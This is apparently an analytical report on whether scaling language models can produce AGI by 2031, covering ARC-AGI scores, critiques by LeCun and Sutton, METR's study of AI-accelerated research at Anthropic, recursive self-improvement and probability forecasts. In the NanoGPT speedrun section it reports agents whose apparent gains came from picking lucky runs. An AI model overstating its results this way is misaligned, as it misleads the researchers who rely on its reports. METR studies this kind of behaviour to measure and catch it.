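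The best scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles are now close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version. But a high score on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't require general intelligence. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with only 75 million parameters, trained solely on ARC puzzles. Training it and generating its answers took about four hours on one processor. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only about 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

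A sceptic can also object that a leading model learns a puzzle from three examples only after more training than a person could complete in a thousand lifetimes. This doesn't matter for most jobs, since employers care how many examples the finished model needs. It matters more if developers have to build thousands of scored practice tasks for every occupation before a model can learn the rest from a few examples. Covering all the work of a well-educated adult could then take longer than five years, even if models could learn any single occupation.

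### Reasoning about unfamiliar problems

If a language model can do little beyond the tasks in its training text, more text would stop helping once it included every task that people write about, and the model would still fail on problems unlike any of those tasks. Chollet (2025) similarly wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization".

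His foundation released a test of this in March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover what each action does, work out what the goal is and then reach it. A score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes:

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

On ARC-AGI-3, a model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores 1% on a level, so trying everything at random gains almost no points. People with no preparation could solve all the games, but The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that every leading model scored below 1%. Using software that people had written for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

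The models made mistakes one would expect from a system that matches new problems to remembered ones. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the foundation's study of 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In one game, Opus had worked out by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never realized that it should aim the container before pouring. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves on that theory.

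That spring, Chollet said any rapid rise in the scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The rise came within six months. The figures below are from ARC Prize, The Decoder and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Month (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, developer's memory features |
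|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 92.5% | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The developer's memory features also keep its hidden reasoning between moves and condense older material when the record gets long. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower figure as the one the test supports. Chollet's rule, which he gave in the dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol, bars software built for the benchmark but allows general features available to every customer. The higher scores count under that rule, and even the lower ones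 are far above the 1% scored in the spring.

Astra also learned the games quickly. With the memory features it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating humans from AI even after models could finish the games. (At the test's launch, the foundation had compared models with the second-best of ten first-time players, which is a harder standard than the median.)

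The leading models' high scores on ARC-AGI-3 seem to reflect more than ordinary puzzle skill. Inkling 2 Small, a model Thinking Machines released in November, gets 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Developers may have trained their best models on many similar games after ARC-AGI-3 came out. That would be ordinary post-training, so it would fit the broad reading, but the high scores would then be weaker evidence of ability on problems that don't resemble games.

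The foundation said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it still holds that view. The games are small, played on grids of coloured squares, and have fixed rules and definite goals. The scores do refute the claim that scaled language models can't in principle work out an unfamiliar environment, but they don't show how well the models would cope in a setting such as a hospital department.

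Some researchers want reasoning that comes with guarantees, as well as success on new problems. AAAI (2025) contrasts formal reasoning, which guarantees a true conclusion from true premises, with the merely plausible reasoning of language models. Of the members who answered its survey questions on reasoning, 62% thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning.

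But human reasoning has no such guarantee either, and AAAI notes that people find guaranteed reasoning hard. AGI, as defined here, only needs to be about as dependable as a competent adult. Without a proof checker or test suite, though, models have to notice their own errors, and the inconsistent answers on Google's test of easy questions suggest that they often don't.

### Models of the physical world

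LeCun makes the best-known argument that language models are a dead end. He told a podcast in 2025 that nobody will reach human-level AI just by scaling them (Fortune, 2025). In his view, they only predict words and lack a world model, which he defined in a lecture at Brown as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that would follow (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). A system with a world model can plan by predicting the results of different actions and choosing the one that leads to its goal.

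He supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. Each eye sends signals to the brain along roughly a million nerve fibres, at about one byte per second each. Both eyes have delivered about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much data as all the text used to pretrain a large model. The child has learned from this data how objects fall, roll and spill, and people never write most of that knowledge down because everyone already has it.

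The calculation is a weaker argument than it looks. Most of the 10¹⁴ bytes repeat what the child has just seen, because successive glances at a room are almost identical, whereas text is less repetitive. People blind from birth learn how objects behave without visual data. The calculation is also an argument only against training on text alone, and developers now train their leading models on images as well.

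LeCun doesn't think that adding video to a next-token predictor would be enough. When someone lets go of a pen balanced on its end, viewers can predict that it will fall but not in which direction, let alone the colour of every pixel in the next frame. He says he spent about ten years trying and failing to get systems to predict every pixel. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), turns each scene into an abstract summary that leaves out unpredictable details, then predicts the next summary. His company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to develop this approach, so he has a stake in the outcome, as do his opponents in the AI companies.

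*From Tokens to States* (2026) replies that LeCun confuses a model's output with its internal representations. Researchers trained a transformer called OthelloGPT only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and found that they could read the state of the board from its internal activity. The model had apparently learned to track the board because this helped it predict the next move. The paper also argues that written-out reasoning lets a language model plan further ahead, and that JEPA belongs at the far end of the same range of designs as language models rather than in a separate category.

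The Othello example shows that predicting tokens can produce a model of a world, which the strict form of LeCun's argument rules out. But an Othello board has 64 squares and exact rules, so the example can't show that a model could learn from text how liquids spill.

LeCun told Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. This autumn, Astra was given tools for running code and played an ARC-AGI-3 game set in a maze with guards and moving patrols. It wrote one program to simulate the patrols and another to check its predictions against what happened. The result is a world model by LeCun's own definition, though of a very simple world. He could answer that it was a symbolic model, since Astra had turned the game into a set of logical rules. He already makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where he says that manipulating symbols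 is the substance of the reasoning. Nobody can reduce a jet engine or a human cell to such rules, and he wants AMI's models to control both.

The AAAI panel takes a position between the two sides. It argues that an agent can't learn how to act just by reading or watching video, because learning about causes requires trying things and seeing what happens. But the panel says this doesn't strictly require a body, and it sees no fundamental obstacle to building agents that learn this way. Post-training already gives language models millions of chances to act and see the results, though mostly in software.

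A model that couldn't clear a table could still be AGI in the sense used here. But it would need to understand what it sees, and most of the mistakes on Google's test came from misreading images. LeCun's objection now looks more like a claim that scaling is inefficient in this area than a proof that it can't work. He expects that within five years researchers will, at best, be on a good path to human-level AI.

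### Learning on the job

A new employee learns which colleague to ask, which figures not to trust and how the boss likes a report written, but a language model's weights stay fixed after training. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write that models learn "essentially *nothing*" once in use. When a model doesn't suit its surroundings, human experts have to collect new data and build another version.

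Dupoux and colleagues argue that a bigger training set can't fix this because real life keeps producing rare cases that no dataset includes. They add that the world changes, so even a perfect dataset would go out of date. They propose a system with one part that learns by observing, another that learns by acting, and a controller that decides when to use each. They also cite Sutskever and Andrej Karpathy, two prominent builders of today's systems, as suggesting that the present approach may be reaching diminishing returns.

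Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks that language models supply only about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Supporters of scaling nevertheless often quote his essay *The Bitter Lesson* because it favours general methods that use more computation. His "big world hypothesis" is that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that the agent's knowledge is always approximate and needs constant updating. He has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

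The obvious solution is to keep adjusting the weights while the model works. But a network can lose old skills when training on new material overwrites the connections they depend on, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton calls this "totally curable" with a method he helped to develop. If he is right, the method that scaling needs to be combined with may already exist, though someone would still have to make it work in a very large language model.

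Sutskever drew a similar conclusion from thinking about people. He told Patel that a human being lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning instead. He imagines a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows very little but is eager to learn and can be sent out to learn a profession. Most definitions of AGI instead describe a system that has already finished learning.

### Whether long contexts can replace continual learning

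Supporters of scaling reply that a longer context might be enough, without a new way of learning. A model's context is all the text it can take into account at once, and the model can learn from it without any change to its weights, as GPT-3 did with worked examples. If the context could hold everything an employee sees, hears and writes in a year, the model might use that record in place of a year's learning.

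Fitting a year of work into a model's context would take a large but plausible amount of memory. At 40,000 tokens a day, a year of 250 working days comes to 10 million tokens. Leading models have had contexts of about a million tokens, or 25 working days, so a full year requires a tenfold increase. Memory is the main physical limit, because the model stores intermediate results for every token in its context. If these take up 100 kilobytes per token (an illustrative but realistic value), a year of work takes up one terabyte. That would have filled an older eight-chip server. Newer racks of 72 linked chips have 14 to 20 terabytes of fast memory, so one rack could hold the working years of a dozen or more AI employees, minus the space used by the model itself.

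A model that can hold a long record in its context may still use it poorly, because few documents run to millions of tokens and pretraining gives little practice with contexts that long. Developers could supply that practice through reinforcement learning, by setting long series of tasks in which success in week 30 depends on something that happened in week 2 and rewarding models that succeed. Over many attempts, a model would learn what to write down, when to look things up and how to revise a belief after a mistake. A million attempts of 10 million tokens each would total 10 trillion tokens, similar to the amount of text in a large pretraining run. If the model still failed to learn something from its context, the developer could retrain the weights every few months on the accumulated records with existing methods.

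Results on ARC-AGI-3 give this reply some support. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between moves and summarised old material instead of cutting it off. The weights were the same in both tests, so better memory alone raised the score about fivefold. Faisal reports that the winning paper in this year's ARC Prize used the same idea, giving a model a full record of what it had seen and done and letting the model search it with code.

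These games are an easy case, though. Astra could reduce what it had learned to notes like "retract10 to2", and it needed them only until the end of the game. A radiologist who has seen 20,000 scans can't write down most of what she has learned from them, but she now notices things she would have missed at the start. Someone whose perception never improved would not have the same skill, even with perfect notes on all 20,000 cases, and a model with fixed weights and a long context might be in the same position. Suitable practice tasks may also be hard to get, since a realistic simulation of a year in an office, with colleagues who react and results that a program can score, is much harder to build than a game.

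One experiment could refute the reply that context can substitute for learning. A company would give an AI agent the same job for a year, with access to all its records, and compare it every month with a fresh copy that had only a ten-page handover note. People in demanding jobs keep improving for many months. The reply would be wrong if the experienced agent's lead over the fresh copy stopped growing after two weeks, and later models with longer contexts and more reinforcement learning did no better.

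The company could also retrain another copy's weights on the same records. If that copy improved and kept its old skills, familiar training methods would have provided what the context couldn't, and the broad reading of scaling could still be true. If it forgot old skills or gained nothing, AGI would probably require a new method.

Continual learning, or getting better at a job by doing it, is the most credible candidate for an ability that scaling may not supply, partly because critics have good arguments and partly because so little evidence exists either way. The usual tests of AI systems can't settle the question. METR compares models with people who are new to a project, and the freelance jobs in the Remote Labor Index come with a complete brief, so a model could do very well on both and still not improve at its job over a year.

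### Original ideas

Critics doubt that scaling can supply original ideas, meaning valuable ideas that nobody has written down before, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people have already written. Dupoux and colleagues list this among the concerns about today's systems, which they say can't learn things beyond current human knowledge without interacting with the world.

The 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is hard to reconcile with that claim, because it contains a construction that was new even to a specialist.

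For each of the year's famous proofs, however, people had already stated the question precisely. The ARC Prize team thinks the results show that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. The team hopes to launch its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027 and will use it to look for what it calls the invention gap, with tasks that require a new idea rather than the use of known ones.

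The models seem to find it harder to choose the question. R&D World describes a trial in which AI agents worked as independent researchers for six days, with budgets of $3,000. They reviewed the literature competently, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers. But they repeatedly pursued weak hypotheses and struggled to use reviewers' comments, and their papers received scores of "reject" or "strong reject". This fits METR's finding about the tests that models designed. Both results probably occur because post-training gives models little direct practice at choices that a program can't score.

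Most well-educated adults do their jobs well without ever publishing an original idea. An AI that could do all ordinary office work but never came up with a good research question would therefore still be AGI in the sense used here. But originality could affect when AGI arrives. If learning on the job does turn out to need a new method, AI models that can help find it could bring AGI much sooner.

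## Whether AI models can find the missing methods themselves

Suppose the critics are right that familiar training methods will never make a language model better at a job over a year. Someone would then have to invent a new way for machines to learn. Language models could still bring AGI within a few years if they helped people make that invention sooner. The argument has four steps:

1. AGI needs a method that nobody has yet, such as a way to keep training a network on new experience without damaging its old skills.
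2. Ordinary machine-learning research can find this method. Researchers propose changes, write the code, run experiments and keep what works.
3. AI models that fall short of AGI can do much of this work.
4. Their help speeds up research enough for someone to find the method, and build an AGI with it, by the end of 2031.

The models in the third step don't need the ability that researchers are looking for. A model that can't improve at a job over a year can still write and run a two-day experiment on how neural networks forget.

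If AGI depended on a newly invented way of learning, scaling alone would not have produced it under either reading of the term, but how we classify it would not change when it arrived.

Even a moderate speed-up could matter. Suppose researchers working at the pace of 2025 would have a 5% chance each year of finding the missing method. Over five years, their chance would be 23%. If AI doubled their pace, they would do ten years' worth of research in that time, and the chance would be 40%. With a speed-up of 1.4 times, it would be 30%.

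### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on the speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff examined the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. They also held about 15 interviews. METR's account of this access appears in thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.)

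Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering all the evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

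METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, though more compute still contributed to progress. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but that none of them explains why it has lasted.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, a number that Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes as very uncertain. The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If Anthropic now progresses at 2.0 times its old pace, AI accounts for 0.8 of the 1.0 increase, and the company would progress at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI therefore makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

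AI mostly helps by assisting people rather than working alone. One Anthropic researcher told METR that "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". But Rodriguez also reports Anthropic's estimate that by August Claude was doing about a quarter of its research work from start to finish, under human supervision, up from almost none early in the year.

Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats this as very weak evidence because the answers came from informal polls that people filled in with little effort.

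The amount of code merged provides another rough check. Anthropic reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa calculates from this that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents have made a researcher more than twice as productive. In a simple model of this kind, someone who spends a third of their time coding becomes 8^(1/3) = 2 times as productive. Kwa (2026) assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

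Outsiders can't check METR's main findings. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR was free to publish its conclusions, but it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

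### How solid the doubling is

Toby Ord, who also questioned OpenAI's loss curve, interprets Anthropic's test scores differently. Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. If AI still accounted for 80% of the acceleration, it would be making Anthropic about 1.3 times as fast as it would be without AI. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the test scores are not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. That may be true, but outsiders cannot settle the disagreement without seeing the unpublished evidence.

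The pace of progress also nearly doubled in 2024, long before agents could do much research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A new training method can therefore produce an acceleration about as large as the one METR measured. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

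METR lists several ways the estimate could be wrong, reprinted in German in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The estimate could be too high because Anthropic's index favours tasks that a program can check, or because the company's earlier progress was unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates have risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated what new models can do in practice.

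Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own earlier ones. METR suggests that the company may have been catching up, or may have trained its models less for these tests than its rivals did. If it was catching up, a forecaster shouldn't apply the doubling to the whole field, because a company can copy what its rivals already know faster than anyone can discover something new.

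Anthropic now says in a filing for its share offering that its rate of progress has doubled by its own standard, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. Its August report had put the speed-up below twofold, though SiliconANGLE notes that the company was less confident of this than before. METR got a figure of 1.97 from the private data behind that report.

OpenAI attributes its gains in 2026 mainly to long-term research and compute, and less to AI, though it says AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models.

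The two accounts are compatible because METR explains the pace of improvement on tests at one company in October, while OpenAI explains a fall in pretraining loss over most of a year. Research that people began in 2024 can produce results in 2026, so help from AI may take longer to affect the loss. But given OpenAI's explanation, its sevenfold acceleration does not measure how much AI speeds up research.

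### How far agents get without people

In July METR proposed the expenditure horizon as a measure of how much research an AI agent can do by itself. It is the budget at which the agent and human researchers would improve a result by the same amount. The agent would achieve more than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. The budget covers human pay and the cost of running the AI and the experiments.

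The crossing point exists because agents find some improvements quickly and then run out of ideas, while people keep finding more. METR compares this to picking apples. A picker who can reach only the low branches soon strips them, and a second picker of the same height doesn't help.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible. Two of the most active contestants estimated that each 1% improvement took them about 16 hours. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. METR then ran six agents on the March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds, and spent more than $10,000 on the experiment.

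The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR reran the final code, so these agents had only been picking out lucky runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements. At METR's estimate of human costs, a horizon of $3,000 corresponds to a 1.2% improvement, or about one second off the record.

METR concluded that agents working alone weren't dramatically speeding up progress on NanoGPT. This doesn't contradict its later findings at Anthropic, because people direct most of the work there. The agents in the July test were also weaker than the models Anthropic uses internally, so the $3,000 figure is probably out of date.

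A future agent may give better value than people at every budget, and so have no expenditure horizon. METR points out that if this held across all of frontier AI research, it would count as automated AI research by many definitions. The speedrun is a favourable case for automation, because each attempt takes under two minutes and produces a single score.

### Pachocki's avalanche

Pachocki thinks AI could suddenly transform research on pretraining algorithms. In his November post, he calls this research more important than the usual focus of discussions about automation, which is replacing researchers throughout the development process. His reason is that better pretraining is the main source of surprising new abilities. He thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

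His main evidence is how suddenly OpenAI's models began to solve famous open problems in mathematics. He acknowledges that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but points out that deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years. A system that could propose and test thousands of simple ideas might find several that everyone had overlooked.

Checking an idea is harder in pretraining than in mathematics, where a program can check a proof with little compute. METR notes that developers may not learn how well a pretraining method works in a frontier model until they have spent millions of dollars on compute. If *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is right that the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, small tests could also lead researchers to reject the best ideas.

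The speedrun shows that people can still find useful methods through small tests. One contestant invented Muon, a procedure for adjusting a network's weights, to train the tiny NanoGPT model faster, and developers have since adopted it widely. By some measures, training a model of this type has become 700 times as efficient since GPT-2, so a lot of progress came from ideas that people could test with little compute.

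An avalanche of this kind would make models better at prediction, but it wouldn't necessarily teach them to learn on the job. It would therefore support the first two premises of the scaling argument more than the third. To gain that ability, the models would also have to find a new method of learning, or use better pretraining to make one unnecessary.

### Whether bottlenecks will stop the speed-up

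Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and an AI that writes code faster doesn't give them more computers. Ege Erdil, who helped to correct the constants in DeepMind's scaling formula, has long made this objection to forecasts of explosive progress. He argues that research effort and computing power grew together in the past, so history doesn't show that extra researchers would have achieved much without extra chips.

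In METR's speedrun study, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. If experiments are 80% of the cost, even an AI that was free to run would reduce the total by only a fifth. However, METR thinks its setup was inefficient because the agents had continuous access to four servers and ran more experiments than they needed.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that research staff would have to become about five times as productive to double the overall pace of progress. Anthropic has implied that the required gain is much higher. If each fivefold gain in productivity doubles the pace, the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would nearly triple it. METR found that the pace had only doubled, and it doesn't attribute all of that increase to AI. Either the staff overestimate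 their gains or bottlenecks limit progress more than Greenblatt thinks.

Supporters of the argument reply that better methods also relieve the shortage of compute. If researchers make training three times as efficient, the same chips can run three times as many experiments at a given level of ability. METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data, and saw no evidence of one that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But METR isn't confident in this conclusion, its understanding changed several times during the study, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. The finding also covers only a small part of the period to 2031.

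Research may have diminishing returns, with each improvement harder to find than the last. METR notes that economists usually describe this with a number r, and cites Erdil and colleagues for estimates of it. Each time the total research effort to date doubles, efficiency is multiplied by 2ʳ. Suppose AI does all the research, and the amount it does each month rises in proportion to efficiency, because the same computers can run more AI researchers when models are more efficient. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

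Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. If the first doubling takes 12 months and r is 1.5, the next two take 9.5 and 7.6 months. If r is 0.7, they take 16 and 22 months. A shortage of compute makes acceleration harder to sustain. For example, if twice as many AI researchers produce only 41% more research because they share the same chips, r has to be above 2 for the doublings to get shorter.

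The speedrun gives a little evidence that returns to human effort aren't falling quickly. METR estimates that the effort behind each successful contribution has stayed about the same since January 2025, and that each contribution has produced a similar percentage improvement. This surprised METR, which had expected the effort to rise. Its estimate relies on two interviews and an AI model's assessment of how much work each contribution took, and the contest is tiny compared with a frontier training run.

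The argument that AI models could help find a missing method doesn't require progress to keep accelerating. Diminishing returns could rule out an explosion and still leave research running at twice its old pace for five years, which in the earlier example raised the chance of finding the method from 23% to 40%. But faster research speeds up the search for a particular method only if people or models are looking in the right place.

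Choosing what to look for may be the hardest part of the search to speed up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is much worse at choosing which goals to pursue. Erdil has argued that research jobs require much more than abstract reasoning, so AI may not be able to automate them fully until it can do most other jobs too. Good judgement about research also tends to come from years of experience, so AI models may need to be able to learn from long experience before they can lead the search for methods that would give them that ability.

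People can supply that judgement for now. A research team could turn learning on the job into a well-specified problem by giving a model a year of work records in order, scoring it on each new week's tasks and checking that it kept its old skills. Agents could then try thousands of ways to raise the score, which is the kind of work they do well. The results would be useful only if a higher score on old records also meant that the model would learn in a real job.

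## How forecasters turn the evidence into a probability

The first AGI will come either from scaling alone or by some other route. For any deadline T, therefore,

P(AGI by T) = P(AGI by T through scaling alone) + P(AGI by T through another route)

Most published forecasts give only the probability of AGI by any method, which is an upper limit on the probability for scaling alone. To estimate the latter, a forecaster has to multiply that figure by the probability that scaling was the method, given that AGI has arrived by the deadline. This second probability is probably higher for early deadlines, because people need time to find a new method, develop it and build it at full size. AGI in 2028 would almost have to come from methods close to today's, but by 2045 it could come from one nobody has thought of yet.

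The equation also constrains sceptics. Some people who think language models can't reach AGI put the chance of any AGI within seven years below 0.1%. To justify this, they need two separate arguments, one against scaling and one against everything else, and the second is much harder to make. Past methods give little guidance on how long a new one would take. The first GPT model appeared in 2018, and seven years later its descendants were in use worldwide. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how to adjust a network's weights, took about four decades to get from a 1970 thesis to the image-recognition network that made it famous. Nobody knows which of these the next method would resemble, or whether somebody published the right idea ten years ago, in which case part of the delay has already passed. Small research groups can also now afford large experiments, since a training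 run the size of GPT-3's costs a few hundred thousand dollars.

Other doubters of language models would still give AGI about a 20% chance of arriving within a decade if current progress stalled. At a constant annual rate, that is 2.2% a year, or 11% over five years. A forecaster who gave scaling alone a 10% chance of producing AGI by 2031, and applied the 11% to the other 90% of cases, would put the chance of AGI by any route at about 20%.

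### Multiplying the steps

One way to estimate either probability is to list every step that has to happen, give each a probability assuming the earlier ones succeeded, and multiply. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Ari Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. The contest asked about AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They took this to include physical work and to require deployment at scale.

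| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
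| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%, and the cost step lowers it the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second and that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. They expected hardware to improve by no more than a hundredfold in 15 years. An AGI that needed as much computation as a brain would still be about a thousand times too expensive, so this step succeeds mainly if AGI needs far less computation.

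Much of the gap between 0.4% and other forecasts comes from the definition of AGI. This report's definition doesn't require robots, mass deployment or a particular price. Leaving out the steps for those three requirements raises the product to 9%. Multiplying only the first two steps gives 24%, which may be a better comparison because a war or new law after the invention of AGI would delay only its use.

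The usual objection to multiplying the probabilities of separate steps is that the steps depend on one another. Suppose a plan has three steps and each looks 40% likely on its own. Multiplying gives 6.4%. But suppose there is a 40% chance that AI research goes well, in which case each step has an 85% chance of success. If research goes badly, each step has a 10% chance. Each step is still 40% likely overall (0.4 × 85% + 0.6 × 10%), yet the chance of all three is 0.4 × 0.85³ + 0.6 × 0.1³, or 25%, about four times the first estimate. The chance is higher because success at the first step is strong evidence that research is going well. The second step then becomes 74% likely and, if it also succeeds, the third becomes 83% likely.

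Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also leaves out the chance of reaching AGI without one of them. If AGI had a 10% chance of arriving by another path when this one failed, the total would rise from 25% to 32%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated both objections. They chose steps general enough to cover many kinds of AGI, and they estimated each step's probability on the condition that earlier steps had succeeded. They expected that in a world on its way to AGI, companies would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today, but governments would regulate more and countries would be more likely to go to war. Dependence between steps therefore lowers some of their probabilities. This is a fair answer to critics who say only that the steps are correlated. But the objection about correlation still has force for the early steps. Once someone has invented the algorithms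 for AGI, many more researchers, some of them artificial, would be working on fast learning and low cost, so 40% and 16% look pessimistic for those steps.

They concede that a framework which multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps at 80% each multiply to about 11%, and ten at 90% to about 35%. Few people would consider 80% pessimistic for a single step, but they may not have the patience to check, for each of the ten steps, whether the estimate should be 97% instead.

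Estimates built from a few measurable steps are easier to judge. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) used two steps to estimate the chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. The first was whether models would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of that year, and the second was whether the rest of what full automation requires could then follow in the time left. Both seemed unlikely. Anyone can check the first step at the start of 2028, and a forecaster can revise the second without redoing the whole estimate.

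### Extrapolating to an Automated Coder

In a second method, forecasters choose something that is growing, decide what level would count as success, and estimate when the trend will reach it. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has developed this method further than any other forecaster covered here. *AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The first milestone the group forecasts is the Automated Coder, an AI good enough at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

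Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published a simple version on 16 August. It needs three numbers, for which Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, gave these median estimates:

- AI currently makes software engineers at the leading companies 2 times as fast.
- The gain, meaning the speed-up minus one, doubles every 5 months.
- An Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times.

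The calculation uses the gain, meaning the speed-up minus one, because a speed-up of 1 means AI makes no difference. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months per doubling, that is a little over 21 months. Counting from August 2026 gives an arrival date of May 2028 for the Automated Coder.

| Present speed-up | Doubling time of the gain | Arrival |
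|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 8 months | June 2029 |
| 1.2 | 8 months | about the start of 2031 |

All these inputs are defensible, except perhaps in the most extreme combinations. The 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April. The 1.2 comes from a METR study, which found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought those figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest possible value.

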